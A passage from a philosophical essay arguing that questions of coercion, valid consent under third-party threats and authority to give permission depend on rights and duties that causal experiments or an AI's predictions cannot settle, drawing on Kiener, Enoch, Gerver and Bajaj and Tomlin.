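Experiments on Tess and her doctor can show that she would refuse if nobody threatened her, that he threatens her because it works, and how she would fare under any baseline that somebody specifies, but they can't show whether his threat is wrongful.

Kiener compares a robber who says "give me the money or I will shoot" with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The penalty for refusing is the same. On *moralised* views, only illegitimate proposals can coerce. On *non-moralised* views, both coerce, but defenders of these views often admit that they still need a value judgement to say when coercion invalidates consent.

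Counting a person's options doesn't help determine whether their consent is valid. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says coercion includes cases where someone acts because they have no acceptable alternative. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial with a rich woman whose only life-saving drug has terrible side effects. Neither has a decent alternative, yet few people would object to the woman's doctor treating her. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) proposes a more specific baseline, on which the most serious threats are those to basic capabilities such as life and bodily health, but somebody still has to decide which capabilities are basic.

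Even a threat that everyone agrees is wrongful may invalidate one agreement and not another. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) gives the example of a man threatened by a villain. His consent is invalid if he agrees to pay the villain, but if he hires a bodyguard because of the threat, he owes the bodyguard the money. Enoch explains the difference by who was already entitled to what. The villain had no right to make the man's safety conditional on payment, whereas the bodyguard had no duty to work for free.

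*Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Gerver, 2021) argues that consent given under third-party coercion can be valid if the person's options include everything the recipient has a duty to offer and nothing the recipient has a duty not to offer. *Consenting under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) denies that such consent can be fully valid and argues that it can be partially valid. These views depend on people's rights and duties towards one another, which a mechanised causal graph does not contain.

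The same is true of the authority to give permission. A patient may want the next available kidney, understand the operation and adapt to every change in its risks, but this doesn't entitle them to a kidney meant for someone ahead of them on the waiting list. An AI's confident prediction that Nora would agree to a treatment is no substitute for asking her, unless she is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide.

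If Nora's brother makes her decisions, the discovery algorithm attributes them to him, but the body is still hers. If she tears up the form, the doctor has to stop, even if her brother strongly approves of the drug.
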